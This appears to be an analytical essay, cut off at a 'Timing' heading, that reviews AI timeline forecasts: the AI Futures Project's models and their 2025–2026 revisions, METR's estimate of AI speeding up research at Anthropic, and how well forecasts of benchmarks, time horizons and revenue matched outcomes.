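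The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, has published forecasts for several milestones. Some are much harder to reach than others, so only dates for the same milestone are comparable.

| Milestone | Definition |
|---|---|
| Superhuman Coder | AI that matches a company's programmers if all of them were as good as the best, worked 30 times faster and had 30 copies each |
| Automated Coder | A leading AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming |
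| Superhuman AI Researcher | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |

### What *AI 2027* assumed

*AI 2027* appeared in April 2025 with a model of when a Superhuman Coder would arrive. The simpler version extended METR's trend in time horizons to the length the milestone seemed to require, then adjusted for AI speeding up the research. With median settings, it gave January 2027 if each doubling of the time horizon came more easily than the last, and September 2028 if the doublings kept a steady pace.

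The *AI 2027* model had no diminishing returns to research, as AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) later acknowledged. The forecasters wrote that they had left them out without realising it. In their model, if AI permanently doubled the pace of software research, the growth rate of efficiency also doubled permanently, so a gain of 3x a year became 9x a year. Davidson's model had included diminishing returns, so a one-time increase in research effort sped up progress only for a while.

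Their model also counted only labour and left out the chips that researchers need for experiments. It assumed that AI would speed up research considerably before reaching the Superhuman Coder milestone. AI that was halfway there, measured in orders of magnitude of effective compute, would provide half of the final speed-up on a logarithmic scale. For example, if a Superhuman Coder would make research four times as fast, AI at the halfway point would already make it twice as fast. A bug made these intermediate speed-ups even larger.

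In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced this model. Under the median settings of Eli Lifland, one of its forecasters, the predicted date for a Superhuman Coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031.

| Change to the model | Delay |
|---|---|
| Less speed-up from AI before the milestone, including diminishing returns | 2 years |
| Compute for experiments as an input to research | 1 year |
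| Slower projected growth in compute and staff | 1 year |
| New parameter values, mostly for time horizons | 1 year |

About three of the five years therefore come from how the model turns research into better algorithms. New data account for only 0.6 years, because time horizons at an 80% success rate had grown more slowly than the old settings predicted.

### The AI Futures Model, step by step

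The new model simulates one leading company and repeats the same loop:

1. People and AI do research. AI first helps with coding, which lets the company carry out experiments faster. Later it also contributes research taste, meaning skill at choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results.
2. The model combines this labour with the compute available for experiments. If the company has plenty of coders but few chips, extra coding helps less and less.
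3. The combined research effort raises software efficiency, and each further gain takes more effort than the last.
4. The resulting effective compute determines how good AI is at coding and at research taste, and the loop starts again.

The AI Futures Model has a loop similar to the one in Davidson's model, but it sets the compute requirement differently from both that model and Bio Anchors. The forecaster starts with METR's measurements of time horizons on coding tasks and guesses how long a horizon an Automated Coder would need. The requirement is the effective compute at which the trend in time horizons reaches that length. Because the trend depends on effective compute rather than the calendar, the predicted date moves later if companies run short of chips and earlier if AI speeds up research.

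The time-horizon trend need not be a steady exponential. AI that beats people at coding tasks of any length would have an infinite time horizon, and steady doubling never reaches one. The AI Futures Project therefore prefers a curve on which the doublings get easier. When Kokotajlo switched his settings to steady doubling, his date for an Automated Coder was delayed by five years, to 2034. With steady doubling at the faster pace of recent models, about every four months, the date was 2030.

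Once AI has automated coding, the new model's results depend mainly on research taste. In the takeoff model that accompanied *AI 2027*, which included diminishing returns, each doubling of research speed took between 64% and 78% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 70% as long as the last, even infinitely many doublings would take only 20 months in total. In the new model's median case, each doubling takes 20% longer than the previous one if only research taste improves. Better algorithms alone then bring ever slower gains, and a fast takeoff also needs more chips. But the uncertainty is large, and the doublings get faster in 38% of simulations.

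The forecasters use their own judgment to adjust the model's results. With Lifland's settings, the model gave a median of late 2030 for full coding automation. He moved this to mid-2032 to allow for mistakes in the model and shortages of data, since the model assumes that data improves in proportion to algorithms. Kokotajlo intuitively expected an earlier date than his settings produced, but he mostly deferred to the model.

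### April and August 2026

The forecasters soon reversed much of this delay. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved their dates for an Automated Coder about a year and a half earlier, and in August they moved them earlier again.

| Forecast of an Automated Coder | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before April 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | not given |
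| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | not given |
| August 2026, median | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |
| August 2026, 10% to 90% range | January 2027 to April 2030 | June 2027 to October 2070 | January 2027 to January 2050 |

The main reason in April was that time horizons were growing faster than expected. METR had released a new version of its test with a steeper trend, and recent models had kept up the fast pace seen since 2024. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5.

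Kokotajlo also lowered the requirement for an Automated Coder. He had thought it would need to complete three-year tasks 80% of the time, but he reduced the length to one year because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles steadily every four months, this change brings the date forward by about six months. Kokotajlo and colleagues also gave some weight to other signs, including the rapid growth in revenue from coding agents. They noted that *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) had found events moving at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, which implied an Automated Coder in 2028.

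None of these reasons involves a new measurement of algorithmic progress. Better algorithms may well have helped lengthen time horizons, but the forecasters did not need to know by how much.

By August they had become dissatisfied with time horizons. Nobody knew what length corresponded to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite length did, and people strongly disagreed about the shape of the trend. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, therefore added two other ways to set the requirement, one using AI companies' revenue and one using coding uplift, which is how many times faster programmers at these companies work because of AI. They liked coding uplift best, and a simple version of it fits on one line:

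months to an Automated Coder = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1))

Subtracting 1 from the speedup leaves the part that comes from AI. Kokotajlo estimated that programmers were working twice as fast, that the AI part was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponded to a 20x speedup. The formula gives 5 × log₂ 19, or about 21 months, which puts the Automated Coder in May 2028.

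The present uplift is hard to measure, though. A METR study found 1.04x to 1.2x, which is probably too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4x in an April survey, which may be too high. With Kokotajlo's other settings, an uplift of 1.2x gives a date of about May 2029, and 4x gives September 2027. The doubling time affects the date about as much. The survey answers, corrected for one unusually strong model, suggest a doubling time of about 3.5 months, which would bring the date for a 2x uplift forward to November 2027.

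Estimates based on coding uplift, revenue and time horizons gave similar dates, which Lifland and colleagues found somewhat encouraging. The agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the three measures were independent, because better coding agents raise all of them.

### METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace

From August to October 2026, METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute and staffing. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though figures near 1.3x or 3x would not have surprised it.

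The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that scores since October 2025 had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5x to 2.8x). Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1x to 2.9x. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4x. METR suggested that the gap might exist because the index understates Anthropic's earlier progress or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

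Unreleased models also affect the result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic's public models alone are compatible with a single jump, when the company introduced its Mythos model, and an otherwise unchanged pace. The company's internal models make that explanation hard to maintain.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR guessed AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but thought other causes had probably played a larger part in late 2025. Capabilities can improve faster without AI doing the research. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models.

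Readers cannot check the 80% because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR added that much of this evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. The public evidence therefore supports some acceleration at Anthropic reasonably well, a doubling less well, and any estimate of how much of the acceleration AI caused least well.

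### What a doubling implies for algorithms

If the pace of Anthropic's overall progress doubled while training compute stayed on trend, the pace of its algorithmic progress must have more than doubled. Suppose the index rises in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute, which had been growing 12x a year, 4x from compute and 3x from algorithms. To double the index's pace, effective compute must grow 144x (12²) a year. Compute still contributes 4x, so algorithms must contribute 36x, which is 3.3 times their previous rate in orders of magnitude.

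Cotra, who now works at METR but took no part in the study, estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that algorithmic progress has become about 2.5 to 3 times faster. She then works out how much faster researchers must be to produce that increase. In a simple model where labour and experiment compute are equally important, output rises with the square root of labour, so making algorithmic progress two to three times faster takes four to nine times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so she suggests that researchers might now have to be about 10x faster. Anthropic's staff gave a similar figure, about 12x, in informal polls.

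These figures are far above any in Bio Anchors, which assumed that algorithms improved by at most 1.41x a year. But they describe one company over one year, and they depend on METR's estimate, which is uncertain. If the true acceleration were 1.4x, the same calculation would give algorithmic progress of about 8x a year instead of 36x.

### The November revision

Five days after METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published a new forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They took METR's estimates to mean that AI alone was speeding up overall progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. Attributing 80% of an increase from 1x to 1.9x to AI gives roughly this figure. This is a much larger effect than making employees 1.7 times as productive, since employees are only one input to research and algorithms are only one input to progress.

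Even with Kokotajlo's August settings, the most aggressive of the three forecasters', the model had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7x or more in November 2026. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15x to 1.3x for the year. Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI's contribution was now five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, although measured capabilities had been lagging behind it.

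The forecasters changed their headline milestone to the Superhuman AI Researcher. Kokotajlo had previously given a 50% chance that one would arrive before 2029. They all now thought one would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. For the harder milestone of Top-Expert-Dominating AI, they gave chances of 35% to 65% that it would arrive before 2028.

They reached these dates by several methods:

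| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations that match 1.7x in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent growth in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the research speed-up that comes with each point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Extending the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
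| Extending the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The February date deserves the least trust. The forecasters got it by keeping only the simulations that agreed with METR's estimate, and those simulations were rare and extreme under the forecasters' own August settings. In the typical simulation they kept, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. If real AI systems had worse taste than that and were speeding up research in some other way, the date is too early. The date moved later when the forecasters also required a speed-up of 1.2x in May 2026, which made the growth since then less sudden than in most of these simulations.

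Lifland and colleagues tested whether wrong parameter values or missing mechanisms explained their model's error, but reached no strong conclusion. One of their leading explanations involves the effect of coding AI that falls just short of an Automated Coder. They also inferred that each additional point on the capabilities index had recently sped up research more than the previous point. Both ideas relate to the December 2025 revision, which had moved the forecast dates later partly by reducing the modeled effect of AI that could not yet automate coding. *AI 2027* had assumed a larger effect, partly because of a bug, and may have been closer to the truth on this point by accident.

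### Did AI cause the acceleration?

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that Anthropic's researchers may have improved algorithms faster because they had more chips for experiments. METR ruled out training compute as the main cause, but not experiment compute. In Greenblatt's model, doubling experiment compute relative to its trend speeds up overall progress by 1.24x. A company whose researchers become more productive also has good reason to give them more chips.

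This is a serious objection, but Tadepalli has no figure for how much experiment compute Anthropic added. If that compute doubled relative to trend, dividing 1.9 by 1.24 still leaves about 1.5x for everything else, which is more than Greenblatt had expected from AI.

Tadepalli also doubts the speed-ups that staff report. If AI made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic should be willing to lose 98% of its researchers rather than give up its best models. OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, and the median answer was 40% of headcount or 30% of the team's compute. Tadepalli calculates that this implies researchers are only about 1.3 times as fast, which would make overall progress 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast. But OpenAI's researchers were comparing its newest AI with GPT-5.2, which was already useful, so their answers don't include GPT-5.2's own contribution.

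Even if AI automates AI research in 2027, it may not soon match experts in other fields. Tadepalli notes that progress in those fields could depend on collecting data outside AI companies, and METR's study contains no evidence on this point. This objection applies to the forecast for Top-Expert-Dominating AI but not to the one for a Superhuman AI Researcher. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher arriving in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

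### Where the guesswork is now

The AI Futures Model still needs a starting rate for algorithmic progress, but a mistake in that rate partly cancels out, as it did in Crox's rerun of the Takeoff Speeds model. Suppose time horizons double every five months, an Automated Coder needs ten more doublings, and training compute has been growing 4x a year. If one forecaster thinks algorithms have been improving 3x a year and another thinks 1.5x, the second will set a lower requirement for an Automated Coder.

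| Assumed algorithmic progress | Implied gap | Years if compute keeps growing 4x | Years if compute growth slows to 1.5x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x a year | 4.5 OOM | 4.2 | 6.9 |
| 1.5x a year | 3.2 OOM | 4.2 | 9.2 |

The two forecasters agree on the date as long as compute keeps growing at its old pace. In a model with a fixed requirement of 4.5 orders of magnitude, like the requirements in Bio Anchors, their dates would be 1.6 years apart. The rate of algorithmic progress matters again once compute grows more slowly, because algorithms then have to supply more of the growth.

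METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) counts 33 parameters in the AI Futures Model and finds that one of them, a guess about how much easier or harder each doubling of the time horizon is than the last, can move the date for an Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. No plausible correction to estimates of past algorithmic progress would move it that far. METR's alternative has only eight parameters, which makes its assumptions easier to see but no better supported.

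Benchmarks may also be a poor guide to the work that AI must automate. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared time horizons inferred from benchmark scores with the length of real tasks that AI completes inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as those at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. If real tasks are the right standard, a factor of 33 would delay automation by about five doublings, or 20 months at one doubling every four months. Naam finds that the gap has been widening, and the delay would be longer if that continues. A forecaster can allow for this by requiring a very long time horizon on the benchmark, but would again have to guess how long.

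Coding uplift and research speed-up are closer to the inputs the model needs, and companies can measure them as they change. METR's evidence contradicted the August forecast within three months. But outsiders can correct forecasts this way only if companies share the data with them.

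## How well did the forecasts match what happened?

Forecasters predicted AI benchmark scores fairly well for 2025, but in 2026 AI passed many of their forecasts months or years early. They also underestimated AI companies' revenue. However, data from inside those companies show that AI completes much shorter tasks in real research than its benchmark results suggest. The debate is mostly about when AGI will arrive, and nobody can score those forecasts yet.

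### Why nobody can score an AGI date yet

Forecasters are well calibrated if their stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance should happen. Checking this takes many forecasts with known outcomes, but the arrival of AGI is a single event that hasn't happened yet.

Cotra's Bio Anchors report gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031. The Metaculus median for the first general AI system is now April 2030, so Metaculus forecasters give about even odds to a timeline that Bio Anchors gave less than 10%. Opinion has moved a long way, but this doesn't prove Bio Anchors wrong, because the median is itself a forecast and the two milestones differ. Even the arrival of transformative AI by 2030 wouldn't prove it wrong, since about one in ten events that a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 10% chance should happen.

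An early arrival of AGI would still count against Bio Anchors. Suppose Bio Anchors gave a 9% chance of AGI by April 2030 and today's forecasters give 50%. AGI by that date would favour today's forecasters by 50 to 9, or about 5.6 to 1, while no AGI by then would favour Bio Anchors by only 91 to 50, or about 1.8 to 1.

Until then, forecasts of benchmark scores, revenue and time horizons have to serve as a substitute, since their outcomes are known within a year or two. The substitute is imperfect because two people can agree about next year's scores and still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive, if one of them thinks benchmarks are a poor guide to it.

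### One-year forecasts for 2025

The best-documented test is a survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress. For *AI 2025 Forecasts*, Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) collected predictions from 421 people between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. Most respondents had some professional or academic experience with AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so the group was unusually bullish.

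Epoch AI compared the forecasts with the outcomes. Some respondents also gave a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the true value, and the last column shows how many of those ranges did.

| Question, for the end of 2025 | Starting value in the survey | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% ranges that held the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research problems (1 = an expert's solution) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
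| SWE-bench Verified, fixing real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2%, or 24% after o3 | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% | 73% |

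About 77% of the 906 ranges contained the outcome, close to the ideal 80%. But there were only seven outcomes, and people who read the same news tend to make the same mistakes. The share varied from 58% to 87% across questions, which better indicates how far a single forecast could go wrong.

The near-perfect median forecast for FrontierMath was partly luck. OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open and reported a score of about 24%, twelve times the previous best. The median of the forecasts made before the announcement was about 30 percentage points too low, and the median of those made afterwards was about 10 points too high. The overall median was accurate because it combined the two sets of forecasts.

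Out-of-date information explains much of the two largest misses. The survey gave 35% as the best Cybench score, but a US government institute had already measured 45% for o1. Respondents expected a rise of 27 points. The same rise from 45% would have put their forecast at 72% and halved their error. The survey's revenue figure was also several months old, and the true rate at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the old figure. The same multiple of the newer figure is about $22 billion, which is still a large miss because revenue grew 4.8-fold in a year.

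The survey also asked how likely OpenAI was to raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median answers were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological and similar weapons. Epoch AI counts all three as having happened. The Brier score, a common way to grade such forecasts, is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). These medians score 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. Three events are too few to judge the group's calibration, but these forecasts were clearly less impressive than those for benchmarks.

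Respondents who expected AGI by 2030 forecast the benchmarks about as well as those who expected it later. The second group did slightly better, but the difference was small enough to be chance (p = 0.39). The results for 2025 therefore give no reason to trust one group's AGI forecasts over the other's.

### Forecasts for 2026

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with the following 18 months of progress. Many of the forecasts came from LEAP, a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute that includes AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Todd concluded that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

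| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, competitive programming | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
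| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of the largest AI company | *AI 2027*: $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion |

Todd expected more progress than most of the panel on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro, so the typical forecasts for those two were even further off than his. But most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

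Scoring forecasts before their deadlines creates a bias, because a forecast that was too slow can be identified as soon as AI reaches the predicted level, while one that was too fast can't be counted as a miss until its deadline. Todd's forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the end of 2026 may turn out too high, but in October it did not yet count as a miss. His comparison therefore probably overstates how one-sided the errors were. He is also not a neutral judge, since he wrote a prominent article in March 2025 arguing that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, although he reports his own misses.

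Todd's verdict on company leaders is generous. By his rule of thumb, whatever they expected within six months took six to 18 months, which is up to three times as long as they forecast. Todd joined the panel in August 2025. If the other members forecast the 80% time horizon at about that time, they erred in the opposite direction, allowing 16 months for something that took eight.

Some forecasts from 2025 also clearly overestimated the pace of progress. In August of that year, commenters on *tdko's Shortform* (2025), a LessWrong thread, noted that *AI 2027* had forecast a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the month, when the best model had about 75%. The best score was still below 85% at the end of the year. One of the scenario's curves also showed a time horizon of four hours at 80% success by the end of 2025. GPT-5's horizon was 25 minutes that August, and the best models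 had only just reached three hours the following April. Todd still ranks *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts, with events moving at 70% to 90% of its pace.

The largest miss in Todd's comparison concerns mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences estimated when AI would solve an important open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Their median answer was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof, found by AI agents, that solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow. Todd adds that AI had solved hundreds of other open problems by October. He had given only a 7% chance of such a result by December 2027.

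The proof came in 2026, less than two years after the survey and about 28 years before its median forecast of 2054. The researchers could still have thought 2026 possible, just as the Bio Anchors median of 2052 left room for 2030, though the outcome of that forecast is not yet known.

### Cotra's forecast of time horizons

On 14 January 2026, Cotra predicted that the best model at the end of the year would have a time horizon of 24 hours on METR's software tasks. She gave an 80% chance that it would be above 15 hours and an 80% chance that it would be below 40. She withdrew the forecast on 5 March in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, saying it was much too low (Cotra, 2026).

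The best model in January, Claude Opus 4.5, had a time horizon of about five hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, reached about 12 hours. METR's suite had 19 tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and the new model solved 14 of them at least some of the time. Cotra no longer found it plausible that AI would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months. Her new guess for the time horizon was more than 100 hours.

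Her January forecast was a compromise between the long-run trend and the faster pace of 2025. The table uses Redwood Research's doubling times for both. It starts from five hours in late November 2025, when Opus 4.5 came out, and extends each trend about 400 days to the end of 2026.

| Trend or forecast | Doubling time | Time horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run average | 210 days | 19 hours |
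| Cotra, January | 177 days | 24 hours |
| Pace of 2025 | 135 days | 39 hours |
| Cotra, March | 93 days or less | 100 hours or more |

The January forecast was much closer to the old trend than the March forecast, which required time horizons to grow considerably faster than they had in 2025.

So far, the forecast that Cotra withdrew looks more accurate than its replacement. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR on 20 November that public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, the longest time horizon would reach about 35 hours by the end of the year, above Cotra's January median but inside her range.

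This is only a loose test, because Cotra had the old tasks in mind. Going from five hours to 27 in a year means doubling about every five months, slower than the 3.6 months METR found. One explanation is that equally capable models score lower on the new tasks, in which case the best models might score well above 27 hours on the old ones.

METR can't easily settle this with the old task suite. On its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, and the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. When METR updated the suite in January, it had timed people on only five of the 31 longest tasks and used estimates for the rest.

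*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation tried. However, a plausible systematic error in the human completion times could move the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a reading of 27 hours could correspond to anything from 12 to 62 hours. That range is wider than the 15 to 40 hours Cotra forecast, which makes the measured outcome less certain than her forecast.

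### Task lengths inside OpenAI and Google

Benchmarks may also be the wrong thing to forecast. Naam found 33-fold and 41-fold gaps between benchmarks and real work at OpenAI and Google. He also compared real work with the trajectory in *AI 2027*, again at an 80% success rate, and found gaps of 111-fold and 114-fold. The gaps grew to 133-fold and 177-fold when he used the best model available on 1 September, which he estimated could handle tasks of 26.7 hours. Those ratios imply that AI could reliably complete tasks of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google.

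The estimate of 26.7 hours looks too high. Naam inferred it from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and it roughly equals METR's highest result in November, which used the easier standard of 50% success. A model's time horizon is normally much shorter at 80% success; GPT-5's was 25 minutes, compared with two hours and 17 minutes at 50%. The same ratio would reduce METR's 27 hours to about five, which fits Todd's view that models were on track to reach six hours by the end of the year. The gap with OpenAI's 12 minutes would then still be about 25-fold, rather than 133-fold.

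The choice of success rate also affects how fast AI seems to be improving at real work. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives OpenAI's estimates of how often its agents completed research tasks without help. METR calculates time horizons by fitting an S-shaped (logistic) curve to success rates, and the last two rows below were calculated the same way from OpenAI's figures.

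| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied time horizon at 50% success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied time horizon at 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The time horizon at 50% success doubled about every five months, not far behind the benchmark trend, but the horizon at 80% success barely grew. Naam's conclusion that real-world progress has been very slow therefore depends heavily on using the 80% standard. These are rough calculations from two points on each curve, and the 80% figures extrapolate to tasks much shorter than those in the data. OpenAI's researchers also changed which tasks they delegated, so some of the improvement may come from choosing tasks better.

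An agent that does well at some kinds of work and badly at others will find it hard to reach a high overall success rate. In October, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) put success at 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Some tasks may also be impossible as the researcher described them, an objection Naam responds to. If one task in ten is impossible, an agent needs to complete 89% of the others to reach 80% overall.

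Part of the gap comes from how METR defines task length. It times skilled people who are new to the project, and someone who already knows the code would usually finish sooner. A task that takes an OpenAI researcher two hours may therefore be longer on METR's scale. METR's tasks also come with clear instructions and automatic grading, while much real work has neither. METR has long acknowledged this, and it found time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight than for software tasks. Time horizons can thus differ greatly between two kinds of work while growing steadily in both.

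Other evidence supports Naam's main point. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard expected of an employee. Some of METR's November tests required judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

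An earlier OpenAI post from September, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), was more optimistic. It announced an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That is compatible with the later figures if the intern succeeded at such tasks only some of the time, since a system that completes about a third of tasks lasting four to eight hours will presumably complete some longer ones too.

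Todd and Naam mostly measure different things. AI beat most forecasts of benchmark scores in 2026, but it is much less reliable at real work than those scores suggest. Revenue is the main real-world evidence against Naam, since customers paid far more for AI than even bullish forecasters expected. But those customers may be paying for an assistant that needs supervision, so revenue is weak evidence that AI can do long tasks alone.

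### What caused the errors?

Todd blames the misses mostly on the weight he gave to the older, slower trend. In early 2025, he could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue, so he often placed his forecasts halfway between the two rates, which was reasonable given how little data he had. Cotra did much the same in January 2026, and her forecast has held up against METR's latest figures. Expecting a return to the older trend explains some of the misses, but it was not always a mistake.

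Todd also says he misread benchmark curves because he had not fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% is about as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. Going from 2% to 4% roughly doubles the ratio of right to wrong answers, as does going from 10% to 18%, from 50% to 67%, or from 90% to 95%. A forecaster who extends a straight line will usually guess too low while scores are small and too high when they are near the maximum. Some respondents to the AI Digest survey guessed too high on SWE-bench Verified because they expected scores to keep climbing steeply almost to the maximum.

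The ratio of right to wrong answers on FrontierMath roughly doubled during 2025 if o3 scored 24%, as OpenAI reported, or tripled if it scored about 19%, as Epoch AI found in its own tests. Extending those rates to September 2026 gives a score of about 55% to 60%, far above the 32% that Todd expected by the end of that year. Projecting from this ratio would have removed much of his error, but the actual score was 94%. Even twice the pace of 2025 would have given only about 70% to 80%, so progress in mathematics did speed up.

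Time horizons have a similar problem. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of two minutes and tasks of 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Rapid growth through the easy range could lead a forecaster to overestimate later growth.

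The error in mathematics had a different cause. Todd had expected a wider gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas. He overestimated how much ability new ideas require, which is more like setting a training requirement too high than setting a growth rate too low.

None of these results isolates algorithmic progress. Benchmark scores and time horizons also depend on training compute, how long a model can think and which tools it can use, and few forecasters stated a checkable assumption about algorithms. METR found that Anthropic's progress roughly doubled in speed, mostly because AI helped with research, so faster algorithmic progress is a plausible cause of some misses in 2026. Only Cotra's 2020 model allows a direct test, because she wrote down each input separately. The 65-fold shortfall in efficiency by 2025 was by far the model's largest error in growth.

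## Do the revisions look like learning or like motivated updating?

The revisions look mostly like slow learning, though forecasters also seem to have followed the crowd somewhat. They took a year or more to use published evidence that algorithms were improving quickly. But Cotra's revision and Davidson's new model were both finished before ChatGPT's release made early dates respectable, so following the crowd can't easily explain them. It is harder to tell whether forecasters chose other inputs to produce a particular date, because few of them recorded how they settled on their numbers.

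### What each explanation predicts

Motivated updating means changing a forecast, or refusing to change it, because of what the forecaster wants to be true or wants to be seen to believe. It can be unintentional, as when someone checks unwelcome results more carefully than welcome ones.

Three other habits can look much the same. Slow updaters give new evidence too little weight, or take a long time to notice it. People who follow the crowd revise their forecasts because others have, which is sensible if the others know more. And some people react to publicity, changing their minds after a famous event whether or not they learned anything new from it.

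| Explanation | When the forecast changes | What the change looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | Soon after new evidence | Either direction, and only in the inputs that the evidence concerns |
| Slow updating | Long after the evidence | Several small steps in the same direction |
| Following the crowd | After respected people move | Towards the prevailing date |
| Reacting to publicity | After a famous event | Large, and partly reversed once attention fades |
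| Motivated updating | When the rewards for holding a view change | Towards the convenient date, with other inputs adjusted to fit |

These can overlap. A forecaster may follow the crowd because disagreeing with it is embarrassing, which is also a motive.

### Timing

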